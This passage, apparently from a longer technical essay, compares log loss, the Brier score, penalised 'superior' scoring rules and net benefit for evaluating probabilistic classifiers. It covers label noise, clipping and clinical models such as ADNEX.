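Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 120 of them labelled accept, and 20 of those labels are wrong. A good model gives those 20 cases a low probability of being accepts. The table shows how much the wrong labels add to the model's scores, as a share of the base-rate forecast's score.

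| Probability given to the 20 mislabelled cases | Share of base-rate log loss | Share of base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 28% | 17% |
| One in a million | 43% | 17% |

Mislabelled cases also worsen the Brier score, but extra confidence barely changes it. With log loss, extra confidence can reverse a ranking. A model that gives all the true rejects a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1% is closer to the truth, but it scores worse because the 9,880 correctly labelled rejects lower its mean log loss by 0.0009 nats and the 20 mislabelled ones raise it by 0.0046.

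Log loss is infinite if a model assigns a probability of exactly zero to the true class of even one example. *RCProb* (2026), a study of rules extracted from groups of decision trees, therefore clips probabilities at $10^{-15}$ and also reports the Brier score, which needs no clipping.

There is a good case for keeping log loss's heavy penalty for confident errors. Log loss is proper for the labels as recorded, and if one label in a hundred is wrong at random, no honest forecast of a recorded label should be more than 99% confident. The penalty also helps researchers find wrong labels, since the cases with the largest losses are the first ones they should check. When the labels are right, giving zero probability to an event that happens is a serious error, because someone who believed the forecast would take no precaution, however easy the precaution and however bad the event. Flores and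 colleagues accept that log loss is more sensitive to such risks, and say this may be desirable when one kind of error is far more harmful than the other.

One compromise is to bound log loss by clipping predictions at 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the loss on any case to 6.9 nats. By the formula above, this is the same as ignoring every threshold outside that range, so it suits people for whom neither error is more than 999 times as bad as the other. Clipping at $10^{-15}$ keeps thresholds for decisions in which one error is a thousand trillion times as bad as the other, which nobody faces. A researcher who knows the labels are unreliable and can't check them should clip to a much narrower range or use the Brier score.

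### Should every correct label beat every wrong one?

Some researchers object that log loss can give a wrong answer a better score than a right one. In *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024, final version 2025), Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström give an example with three classes, where the second is the true class.

| | Probabilities | Top class | Log loss | Brier score, summed over classes |
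|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | correct | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| Forecast 2 | 0.51, 0.49, 0 | wrong | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Acting on the top class gives the right answer with forecast 1 and the wrong one with forecast 2, yet forecast 2 does better on both scores. Ahmadian and colleagues call a score "superior" if every correct prediction scores better than every incorrect one. To achieve this with $m$ classes, they add a penalty of $\ln m$ to the log loss of each wrong prediction, or $(m-1)/m$ to its Brier score. On nine sets of sensor and other time-based data with 3 to 13 classes, using the penalised scores to choose between versions of a neural network led to higher F1 than using the ordinary scores.

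One reply is that forecast 2 gave the true answer a probability of 49%, while forecast 1 gave it only 34% and was right by a narrow margin. A doctor who could test for two diseases would prefer forecast 2.

Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, worked out how large the penalty needs to be. The highest log loss a correct prediction can have is $\ln m$, when all the classes are level. The lowest a wrong one can have is $\ln 2$, when the true class ties with one other and the rest have zero. The smallest penalty that separates the two ranges is the difference:

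$$\ln m - \ln 2 = \ln\frac{m}{2}$$

For ten classes that is 1.61, against the original 2.30. For two classes it is zero.

For a binary classifier with a threshold of 0.5, a correct prediction never has a higher log loss than a wrong one. If the predicted label is correct, the true class had a probability of at least 0.5, so the loss is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats. If the label is wrong, the true class had a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$. The two losses can be equal only when both probabilities are exactly 0.5. In the five predictions at the start, for example, the correct ones have losses of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.51 nats, and the wrong ones have losses of 0.92 and 3.91. The same holds for the Brier score, with a dividing line of 0.25.

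The guarantee applies to single predictions, not averages. The earlier model with 95% accuracy and extreme confidence has a log loss of 0.346, which is worse than the 0.254 of the model with 93% accuracy. Adding the original penalty of $\ln 2$ per mistake raises these to 0.381 and 0.303, so the more accurate model still scores worse. The penalty would have to exceed 4.6 nats per mistake to reverse the order.

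At thresholds other than 50%, log loss doesn't always score correct labels better than wrong ones, and it shouldn't. With a threshold of 10%, a case given a 20% probability of accept gets the label accept. If it is a true accept, the label is correct and the loss is 1.61. If it is a true reject, the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.22, because the model gave reject an 80% probability. Ensuring that correct labels always score better would require adding a penalty of at least $\ln 9$, or 2.20, for wrong labels, and the score would no longer be proper. With that penalty and a true probability of 30%, an honest report would have an expected loss of 2.15, while a false report of 9% would have a better expected loss of 1.45.

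Even with many classes, the evidence for large penalties is weak. The original code for the Brier version scales the penalty and the score differently, and Ahmadian shows that with 13 classes this makes the penalty about 28 times the minimum. With a penalty that large, the score ranks models almost entirely by their number of errors, which helps explain why it picked models with a high F1.

Ahmadian then used penalised log loss to choose among saved versions of image classifiers. The table averages four difficult settings with ten classes.

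| Penalty for each wrong prediction | Macro-F1 | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.626 | 0.176 |
| 1.61, the minimum | 0.641 | 0.209 |
| 2.30, the original | 0.648 | 0.226 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 |

Each increase in the penalty raised F1 and worsened calibration. Across all eight settings in the planned analysis, the average gain from the minimum penalty to the original one was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.008. Larger penalties brought no gain on a dataset with 47 classes. Choosing versions directly by error rate did as well as using the largest penalty, so a developer who wants correct labels can choose by error rate.

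Log loss has a related weakness when there are more than two classes. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who tests for one disease after another until a test is positive. Log loss depends only on the probability given to the true disease, but the doctor's costs also depend on how many wrong diseases rank above it. The paper proposes a strictly proper score that measures those costs, and across 597 medical image models it predicted diagnostic costs better than the standard measures did. Binary classifiers don't have this problem, because the probability of one class determines the probability of the other.

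### Does anyone know what 0.414 means?

Few doctors could say whether ADNEX's log loss of 0.414 is good, and comparing it with the base-rate forecast helps only readers who know why that comparison matters. The Brier score is little easier to interpret, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* describes how people misread it.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend evaluating a medical model with AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. They call log loss and the Brier score "not inadvisable, but not essential". Both scores combine how well a model separates patients by outcome and how well it is calibrated, but a developer needs to know which of the two to fix. If separation is poor, the model needs better inputs, whereas poor calibration may mean that the hospital using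 the model differs from the one where it was developed.

Net benefit is also hard to interpret on its own, but a difference in net benefit, unlike a difference in log loss, can be converted into a number of patients correctly treated. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating on everyone and 0.485 for a perfect model. Its gain of 0.014 over operating on everyone is equivalent to correctly treating 14 more malignant tumours per 1,000 patients, with no extra unnecessary operations.

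Flores and colleagues favour proper scores because separate measures can't be added up. If one model has the higher AUROC and another the lower calibration error, there is no rule for deciding which matters more. The two parts of log loss are both in nats, so their sum can be used to rank the models. For readability, they suggest reporting the total as a skill score.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups are addressing different tasks. Van Calster and colleagues are describing one model to its potential users, and they say proper overall scores are more useful for choosing between models. Both groups want thresholds to reflect the harm of each error, and neither would choose a medical model by its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

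Van Calster and colleagues consider AUROC essential as a pure measure of separation, while Flores and colleagues think it suits quotas but object to it when each case gets its own decision. For a calibrated model, AUROC amounts to regret averaged over thresholds drawn from the model's own predictions, so those predictions in effect determine how much each error counts.

The other dispute is about how to choose between two models when their decision curves cross within the plausible range of thresholds. Readers can use the curves to compare the models at their own threshold, whereas a bounded score averages over the range to give a single ranking. The curves are more useful if each hospital can pick its own model. A developer who must release one model for all hospitals has to weight the thresholds somehow, and a bounded score at least makes those weights explicit.
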